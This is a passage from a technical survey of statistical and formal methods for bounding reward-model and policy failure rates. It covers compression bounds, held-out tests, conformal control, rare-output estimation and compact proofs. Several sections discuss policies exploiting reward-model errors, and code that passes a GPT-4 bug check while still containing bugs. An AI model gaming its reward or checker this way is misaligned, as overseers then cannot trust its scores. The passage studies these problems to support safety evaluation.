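| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

These figures agree with the range of 6 to 11 points that Zhu, Alur and Kang report. In every domain the bound was also 9 to 51 points above the pretrained model's accuracy, so fine-tuning provably taught the model something that carries over to new prompts. Some of what it learned may be the required answer format. On database queries, for example, any answer outside a particular pair of tags counts as wrong, and the pretrained model scored only about 4%.

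After compression, the students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' performance. Without compression there would be no usable bound, because the teachers' updates were on average 14,796 times harder to compress. At that ratio, the penalty for the mathematics teacher would be more than 10, on a scale where accuracy cannot exceed 1. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the 3,984 numbers, without a teacher, lowered the bound by 15% on average. An ordinary rank-1 LoRA update to a model half the size gave a bound below that smaller model's original accuracy.

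The bound assumes that the prompts are independent, which is doubtful for the database queries. The 2.5 million questions concern only 16,583 databases, and questions about the same database have a lot in common. The bound can be read as covering new questions about the same databases. Covering new databases would require treating each database as a single example, which would raise the second term in the formula from 4 points to about 46. The linear theory of comparisons has the same problem when labellers rank several answers at once.

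### A PAC-Bayes theorem for a reward model

In *VRM*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove a PAC-Bayes theorem for a reward model trained on comparisons. Their network first draws weights for several objectives, such as honesty and helpfulness, from a distribution that depends on the prompt. It also draws a vector of features for each answer, and a second network computes the reward from these weights and features. During training, a penalty keeps the distributions close to fixed priors.

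The theorem bounds the share of new comparisons that the model ranks wrongly. With probability at least 1 − δ, this share is at most the training error plus

√((D + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln N + 8) / (2N − 1)),

where N is the number of comparisons and D is the KL divergence between the network's distributions and the priors, added up over the whole training set. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that the penalty is small when there is enough data, but they never put numbers into the theorem.

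The penalty does not vanish as N grows. If the average divergence per comparison is κ, then D = κN and the penalty always exceeds √(κ/2). This leaves very little room for divergence. A single feature of one answer with half the standard deviation of its prior adds 0.32 to κ, which alone makes the penalty at least 0.4.

The bound is always above 0.5, so the theorem can't certify that any reward model of this kind beats a coin toss, whatever its data or training. If the weights and features came from the priors, the features of the preferred and rejected answers would have the same distribution, so the model would rank the pair wrongly at least half the time. Pinsker's inequality limits how much the probability of any event can change when one distribution replaces another, and here the limit is √(κ/2) on average. The training error is therefore at least 0.5 − √(κ/2). The bound adds a penalty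 of more than √(κ/2) to this error, which brings the total above 0.5.

The proof also omits a penalty for training the weights. PAC-Bayes requires the models to come from a set fixed in advance, and it adds a penalty for choosing among them. Here the network that produces the distributions has about 4 billion weights, all trained on the same comparisons, but D penalizes only the random draws. Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that an ordinary reward model has a looser bound, but they don't derive that bound.

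None of this counts against the method, which did well in tests, raising accuracy on a cleaned version of the UltraFeedback dataset from 89.0% to 92.4%. These tests are evidence for the design, but the theorem provides no further evidence for it.

### A bit count for a reward model

A developer could get a better bound on a reward model's error by compressing the model as Zhu, Alur and Kang compressed their students. If an update of 7,726 bits, the size of their update for mathematics, were enough to learn from 100,000 comparisons, and the reward model ranked 25% of them wrongly, then with 95% probability it would rank at most 41% of new comparisons wrongly. With a million comparisons, the limit would be about 30%. Only an experiment could show how well such a small update would learn human preferences.

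Another option is to freeze the features and train only the head. With 4,096 features and 4 bits per weight, the head takes 16,384 bits, and the bound on the gap for 100,000 comparisons is 0.24. *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* (2020) makes a theoretical case for a similar design in image recognition, where the network learns features without labels and a simple classifier is then trained on them. A gap of 0.24 is large, but the linear theorem's bound for the same amount of data was no better, at 1.9 for reward gaps that could not exceed 2. That theorem also required the true reward to be exactly linear in the features, while this bound holds for any true reward and even when people's preferences are circular.

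The bit count gives a limit on ranking errors but not on errors in the size of the reward gaps, which affect a policy trained with a KL penalty. An "error" here means disagreement with a recorded choice, so if 75 people in 100 prefer the first answer in every pair, even a perfect reward model has an error rate of 25%.

### What the number covers

Each of these bounds limits the average error on new examples from the training distribution. For a reward model, those examples are comparisons between answers from the reference policy, so the bound does not limit errors on the answers that optimisation selects. An error rate of 41%, or even 0.1%, would still allow the one bad answer in 10,000 from the earlier example.

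Optimising the policy does not invalidate the bounds for verifiable rewards. Zhu, Alur and Kang compute their bound after optimisation, using the final policy's accuracy on its own answers, which a program checks for correctness. If a learned reward model replaced the program, the same theorem would bound the policy's average score on new prompts, but that score can be high even when the answers' true quality is poor.

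Changing the prompts invalidates the number. Zhu, Alur and Kang tested each student on the other three domains, using fresh prompts. In nine of the twelve combinations, the bound was above the pretrained model's accuracy. In the worst case, a student trained on database queries and tested on mathematics, it was 4 points below. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists other reasons a model with low training loss can act unsafely, including a misspecified reward and prompts written by an adversary.

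The bound also applies only to the compressed model, so a developer who computes it for the student and then deploys the teacher has no guarantee for the deployed system. If the developer keeps fresh prompts for a test, the bit count is unnecessary, because testing on 4,096 of them would give a penalty of about 2.4 points for a model of any size.

### Independence from the pretraining data

The bit count leaves out the pretrained model's billions of weights. This is legitimate only if those weights do not depend on the examples used for the bound. Madras and colleagues state the same condition for priors chosen using data. The developer must either choose the prior using separate data or account for the prior's dependence on the data in the bound.

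Suppose a pretrained model has memorised the answers to half of the 456,285 mathematics questions and can solve only 20% of new ones. Fine-tuning it to output the memorised answers takes perhaps 100 bits. Its measured accuracy is then 60%, and the formula would certify at least 57% on new questions, almost three times the true figure. The proof fails because the pretrained weights already contained information about the sample, which the bit count does not include.

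This is a realistic concern for the published bounds. Qwen3.5 dates from February 2026, and the training prompts come from older public datasets, including well-known benchmarks such as MMLU and ARC. Zhu, Alur and Kang do not discuss whether the pretraining data contained these prompts. Some overlap would not necessarily make the bounds wrong, but the stated 95% probability depends on there being none.

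Reward models can meet the condition more easily. If a developer fixes the pretrained model before asking people to compare new answers, the model cannot have memorised their choices. The prompts should also be new, since the model's features may work better on text it has already seen. With public preference datasets, a developer can't be sure the condition holds, because a later model's pretraining data may include them. If a developer tries several pretrained models and keeps the best, the bound must also account for that choice, but choosing among 16 models adds only 4 bits to its complexity term.

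## Results that do not depend on how the network was trained

A developer can certify a system without any theory of its training by testing a sample of its answers. This gives a usable estimate of the failure rate for any reward model, including one whose features changed during training. But someone has to be able to recognise a bad answer, and a test of n answers can't rule out failures much rarer than 1 in n. Proofs about the trained weights could in principle rule out rarer failures, but they need a formal definition of failure, and so far they have given useful bounds only for toy networks.

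### Held-out tests

Suppose people check n answers to new prompts and find no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). At p = 3/n, this bound is e^(−3), just under 5%. The failure rate is therefore below 3/n with 95% confidence.

If people find k failures in n answers, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. When failures are rare, this limit is about 4.7/n for one failure, 6.3/n for two and 17/n for ten. This binomial calculation assumes that the answers are independent and that the developer fixed n in advance. For rare failures, it gives a much tighter limit than Hoeffding's inequality. After 1,000 answers without a failure, the binomial limit is 0.3%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 3.9%.

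A developer who tests only the reference policy has to allow for the effect of optimisation. By the factor-N rule, best-of-100 can make failures at most 100 times as common. To keep best-of-100's failure rate at or below 1%, it is therefore enough to show that the reference policy fails at most once in 10,000 answers. This takes about 30,000 trials if none fails, or about 47,000 if one does.

When scores lie between 0 and 1, training with a KL penalty can increase failures far more, by a factor of up to e^(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

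| Answers tested | Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| From best-of-100 itself | 1% | 300 |
| From the reference policy, to cover best-of-100 | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| From the reference policy, to cover the KL-trained policy | 0.000045% | 6.6 million |

### Why fresh answers are better evidence

Testing the final policy avoids these multipliers. Producing 300 answers with best-of-100 still takes 30,000 draws, but people read only the 300 selected ones.

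A direct test also measures the benefit of the reward model's correct rankings. Suppose 1% of reference answers are bad and the reward model always ranks them last. Best-of-100 then returns a bad answer only if all 100 draws are bad, which practically never happens. The factor-N rule does not use the ranking, so it allows a failure rate of 100 times 1%, or 100%.

However, a direct test covers only the system tested. A new reward model, a larger N or a different mix of prompts requires new answers and new labels, whereas one test of the reference policy covers every reward model and every N up to 100 on the same prompts. Choosing among tested systems also requires a larger test of each one. If a developer tests 20 versions and releases one that passes, each version needs about 600 clean answers instead of 300 to keep the overall confidence at 95%.

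The reward model cannot supply the labels, because it would label the answers it overrates as good. Ideally, the labels should also be more accurate than the ones it was trained on. If annotators overlook half of all failures, 300 answers without a reported failure show only that the true rate is below 2%. The overlooked share may be higher among selected answers, since the reward model was trained on labels from similar annotators and may reward the errors they miss. Where no program can check the answers, a developer needs people with the expertise and time to check each one properly, which is much easier to arrange for 300 answers than for 30,000.

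### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that adjusts a system until its average loss is acceptable, whereas a test only measures how often the system fails.

1. The developer chooses a setting λ that makes the system more cautious, a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as λ increases, and an acceptable average loss α.
2. People label n calibration examples, and the developer works out the loss on each example at every value of λ.
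3. The developer picks the smallest λ for which (total loss + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α.
4. The system uses this λ on new inputs. The expected loss on the next one is at most α.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the n calibration examples and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. If the developer knew the loss on the new example and picked the smallest λ that brought the average loss over all n + 1 examples down to α, then by symmetry the expected loss on the new example would be at most α. The developer doesn't know this loss, so they assume the worst case, which is the 1 added in step 3. This can only make λ larger, and a larger λ never increases the loss.

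*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies the idea to factual errors. The method splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those that score below λ. The loss is 1 if any remaining claim is false and 0 otherwise. With 99 calibration answers and α = 10%, the rule in step 3 allows at most nine of those answers to still contain a false claim. Mohri and Hashimoto report that the method could guarantee correctness 80–90% of the time while keeping most of the original text.

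The 10% limit applies to the failure rate averaged over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples, about 6% of calibration sets would give a system whose true failure rate exceeds 15%. Guaranteeing a very low failure rate takes many labelled examples, because α cannot usefully be below 1/(n + 1). A limit of 1 in 10,000 takes at least 9,999.

The guarantee holds even if the scores are bad, but bad scores can make the system useless. In the earlier example with one bad answer in 10,000, the bad answers outscore all the good ones, and best-of-1,000 fails 9.5% of the time. Suppose the system refuses to answer when the selected score is below λ, and the developer wants failures below 5%. Raising λ removes good answers first, so the system can meet the target only by refusing everything.

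Calibrating on reference answers would be worse, because almost none of them are bad and calibration would miss the failures. The method would choose a λ at which nothing is refused, and best-of-1,000 would still fail 9.5% of the time. Optimisation breaks exchangeability, so the developer has to recalibrate on the final policy's answers. The developer cannot use N as λ either, because the failure rate need not move in one direction as N grows.

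### Evaluating best-of-N from old answers

Sometimes a developer has true outcomes only for answers that the reference policy gave in the past. Schweisthal and colleagues show how to estimate the quality of best-of-N from such data, even with a poor model of the true reward. For each prompt, with one logged answer, their estimate is

predicted reward of the best-of-N answer + w · (observed reward − predicted reward of the logged answer).

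The weight w is the rank-based factor defined earlier, by which best-of-N multiplies the logged answer's probability. For N = 4, an answer at the 90th percentile has a weight of 2.92 and one at the median has a weight of 0.5. If the 90th-percentile answer had a predicted reward of 0.6 but was correct and earned a reward of 1, its prediction error of 0.4, multiplied by its weight, would add 1.17 to the estimate for its prompt.

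Weighting reference answers by w turns an average over the reference policy into an average over best-of-N. On average, the second term therefore equals the true reward of best-of-N minus its predicted reward, which cancels any error in the prediction. A better prediction only narrows the confidence interval. The developer can estimate the weights without bias by drawing more answers and scoring them, and doesn't need the language model's probabilities.

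The theorem is asymptotic, so the intervals reach their stated confidence only as the number of logged prompts goes to infinity. On GSM8K at N = 256, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy in 75% to 90% of runs, depending on the language model and reward model. Intervals based on the prediction alone never contained it. The weights were so uneven that 3,973 logged prompts had an effective sample size of about 25. By that measure, labelling a few dozen fresh best-of-256 answers would have been as informative as the logged prompts.

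The undercoverage also affects the choice of N. For Qwen3.5-4B with the weaker of two reward models, every N above 1 lowered accuracy. Choosing the N with the highest estimate gave a harmful value in 73% of runs. The cautious rule, which uses lower confidence limits, gave one in 14% of runs, although its theorem bounds this rate at 5% in the limit.

The method can also fail without warning. In the example with one bad answer in 10,000, 3,973 logged answers have a 67% chance of including no bad ones. If they include none and the developer uses the reward model's scores as the predictions, every correction is zero. The estimate for best-of-1,000 is then about 1.01 with a narrow interval, while the true value is 0.90.

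### Which rewards can anyone learn?

In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask whether any method can learn to pick good answers from labelled examples, given a class of possible reward functions. In their setting, every answer is either good or bad, and the reference policy gives a good answer to each prompt with probability at least γ. The learner sees m training prompts with k labelled answers each. For a new prompt, it must choose a good answer from k fresh ones.

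Hanneke and colleagues define the alignment dimension of a reward class using pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. There are 2^d ways to mark one answer in each of d pairs. The class shatters the d pairs if, for each of these ways, it contains a reward under which every marked answer is good and every unmarked answer is bad. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which the class shatters some set of d pairs. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable, with finite k and m for any desired accuracy, if and only if this dimension is finite.

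If the dimension is infinite, there are always pairs that the training data give no information about. With at least 4mk² shattered pairs, every method has some problem on which its error rate is at least 1/8 with probability at least 2/7. If the dimension is finite, a method can learn to compare two answers and then run a tournament among the k candidates. If it compares every pair of a good and a bad answer correctly, each good answer beats all the bad ones. A bad answer can beat only other bad ones, so the candidate with the most wins must be good.

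This theorem does not certify any trained model. The earlier reward model with 8 billion weights takes 128 billion bits to describe, so the alignment dimension of its class is at most 128 billion. The dimension is likewise finite for every reward model that fits on a computer. The guarantee also applies to the output of a particular learning algorithm, not to a network trained by gradient descent, and it assumes that the true reward is in the class.

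The theorem also requires a lot of data. Rewards under which an answer is good when a weighted sum of 4,096 features exceeds a threshold have an alignment dimension of at most 4,096. For these rewards, with γ = 0.5, an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, the theorem requires 11 answers per prompt and about 12 billion prompts, if its unspecified constant is 1.

The paper's examples are more relevant to practice, because they show how learning a reward first and optimising it afterwards can fail. In one example, the possible answers are numbered from 1 to 101. On each prompt, answers up to some unknown cut-off are good, and the reference policy gives only the last good answer and the first bad one. Picking the lower-numbered candidate is always right and needs no training data. But a reward function that can only label answers good or bad, and is fixed before the prompt arrives, does hardly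 better than chance: with random tie-breaking, it picks the bad answer at least 49.5% of the time when both are available. A real-valued reward function could avoid this by scoring lower-numbered answers higher, so the example does not rule out ordinary reward models.

Pessimism solves this example by accepting an answer only if it is good under every reward still consistent with the data and the candidates. It fails on another example, where the class has dimension 1 but no candidate on a new prompt is good under all the remaining rewards.

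### Proofs about the trained weights

A different approach is to analyze the trained network directly. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of particular trained transformers. They worked out how each network computes its output, then used that understanding to shorten the proof.

Each network had a single attention layer and had to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Inspection showed that the networks gave more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copied the number with the most attention. The simplest proof doesn't use this mechanism and runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. A shorter proof checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers and uses the network's structure to cover the rest.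 The shortest proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (average over 151 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with up to three distinct numbers | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| Similar length, with a cruder limit on the unexplained parts | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 0.0003% |

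The true accuracy is the 99.92% in the first row. Testing a random sample would usually give a tighter limit on the failure rate than the second proof does. At this accuracy, 300 random inputs have a 79% chance of producing no failures, which would limit the failure rate to 1% with 95% confidence. The proof limits it only to 4.7%, but does so with certainty.

It is impossible to run a language model on every input, even for prompts of 20 tokens. A guarantee would have to rely on compact proofs instead, but Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors accumulate in them. If 100 errors each have a size of 0.01 and random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that includes no information about the signs must allow for a total of 1.

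Another obstacle is that researchers had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove it with a general procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that describes the activity in many layers of a model using one shared list of features. The error limit at each layer is the previous layer's limit times the most that the layer can stretch a difference, plus the new error at that layer. If every layer could double a difference and added an error of 0.01, the limit after 32 layers would be about 43 million.

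The experiments used small language models, mainly one with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The bounds were informative for a single layer of a certain type, but vacuous for the whole model. Much of the error comes from features that affect the same neuron. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy in the description. That should make later proofs tighter, but it has not yet produced a useful bound for a full model.

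For now, compact proofs are more useful for measuring how well researchers understand a network than for certifying reward models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses them mainly this way, since a faithful explanation permits a shorter proof and a tighter bound. A proof about a reward model would also need a precise distribution of prompts and answers and a formula for the correct score.

### Estimating very rare outputs

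Some failures are so harmful that even one in a hundred million answers is too many. Ruling out that rate by testing would take 300 million answers without a failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that need far fewer. They tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers by estimating how often a given token would be the model's top prediction on random inputs. They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, measured the true values with 4.3 billion runs, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs.

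Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the new distribution makes the triggering inputs a million times as likely, and 100 of 10,000 draws produce the output. Each hit counts as one millionth of a hit, so the estimate is 1 in 100 million.

This works only if the search finds the triggering inputs. If it misses a second group of triggers, the estimate omits them and the omission can't be detected from the sample, so a low estimate is not an upper limit. Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling amounts to red-teaming, the practice of searching for inputs that make a model misbehave.

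They also tried a method that needs no triggering input. It records the network's internal activity on n inputs, splits each record into two parts and recombines the parts in all n² ways, as if they were independent. About 65,000 runs provide 4.3 billion artificial samples. The method was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling. Its main weakness, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) explain in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, is that it ensures only that the two parts are uncorrelated, and any remaining dependence tends to make the estimates too high for rare events.

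Parulekar and Liu propose splitting the rare event into stages instead. If an event requires passing eight thresholds in turn, and a tenth of the samples that reach each threshold pass it, the event's probability is 0.1⁸, or 1 in 100 million. Their method moves through the network's internal activity rather than through text, so it too can work without finding a triggering prompt. It was often more accurate than recombination when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate.

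They also criticise Wu and Hilton's comparison of methods, which adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities before scoring them. A developer would not have those probabilities. The new method still depends on a fitted distribution of the network's activity, and an error in that distribution biases the result. None of these methods gives an upper limit that holds with a stated probability.

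The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, aims to estimate such probabilities from a network's weights without running it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for simple networks with random weights. The algorithm starts with the mean and covariance of the inputs and calculates how they change at each layer, including the most important departures from a normal distribution. For networks of width n and fixed depth, and for small enough error targets, it needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling to reach the same mean squared error.

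The algorithm's advantage over sampling is greatest for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with the compute needed for N samples, the algorithm sometimes came within 30% of probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N. But the theorem concerns the average error over random weights, not the error for a given network. The method also relies on the weights being random, and training creates structure that it does not track. The Center's *AlgZoo* says that even matching sampling on a trained model with 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough.

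### Defining a bad answer formally

Labellers decide what counts as a failure in a human test, but a proof needs a mathematical definition of failure. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues make this requirement part of a wider programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces evidence that the system meets the specification.

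The case for this approach is strongest where the specification is exact. For example, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs can replace a learned reward, and a policy trained against it gains nothing from imitating the style of a correct proof. Gross and colleagues note that their form of theorem can cover any aspect of performance that can be formally specified. A developer can also specify only part of what matters, such as that an agent never deletes files outside a given folder. Meeting that condition would limit one kind of harm, regardless of the reward model's errors.

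The main objection is that nobody has a formula for a helpful or honest answer. For code, Wu and Hilton suggest asking GPT-4 whether the code contains any bugs, and defining "buggy" as GPT-4 ending its response with "YES". This is a formal definition because GPT-4 is a fixed mathematical function. But a theorem based on it would be about GPT-4's answers, and a policy optimised to produce code that passes this test could write code with bugs that GPT-4 misses, just as a policy can exploit the errors of a reward model.

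The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats this as a separate problem from estimation. Its plan, described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. ARC's *Competing with sampling* points out that even a perfect catastrophe detector would leave the estimation problem unsolved, because random sampling is too slow when catastrophes are rare. Conversely, for a reward model, even a perfect estimator would only give the rate at which answers fail the detector's test, and people would still have to check whether that test catches the answers they consider bad.
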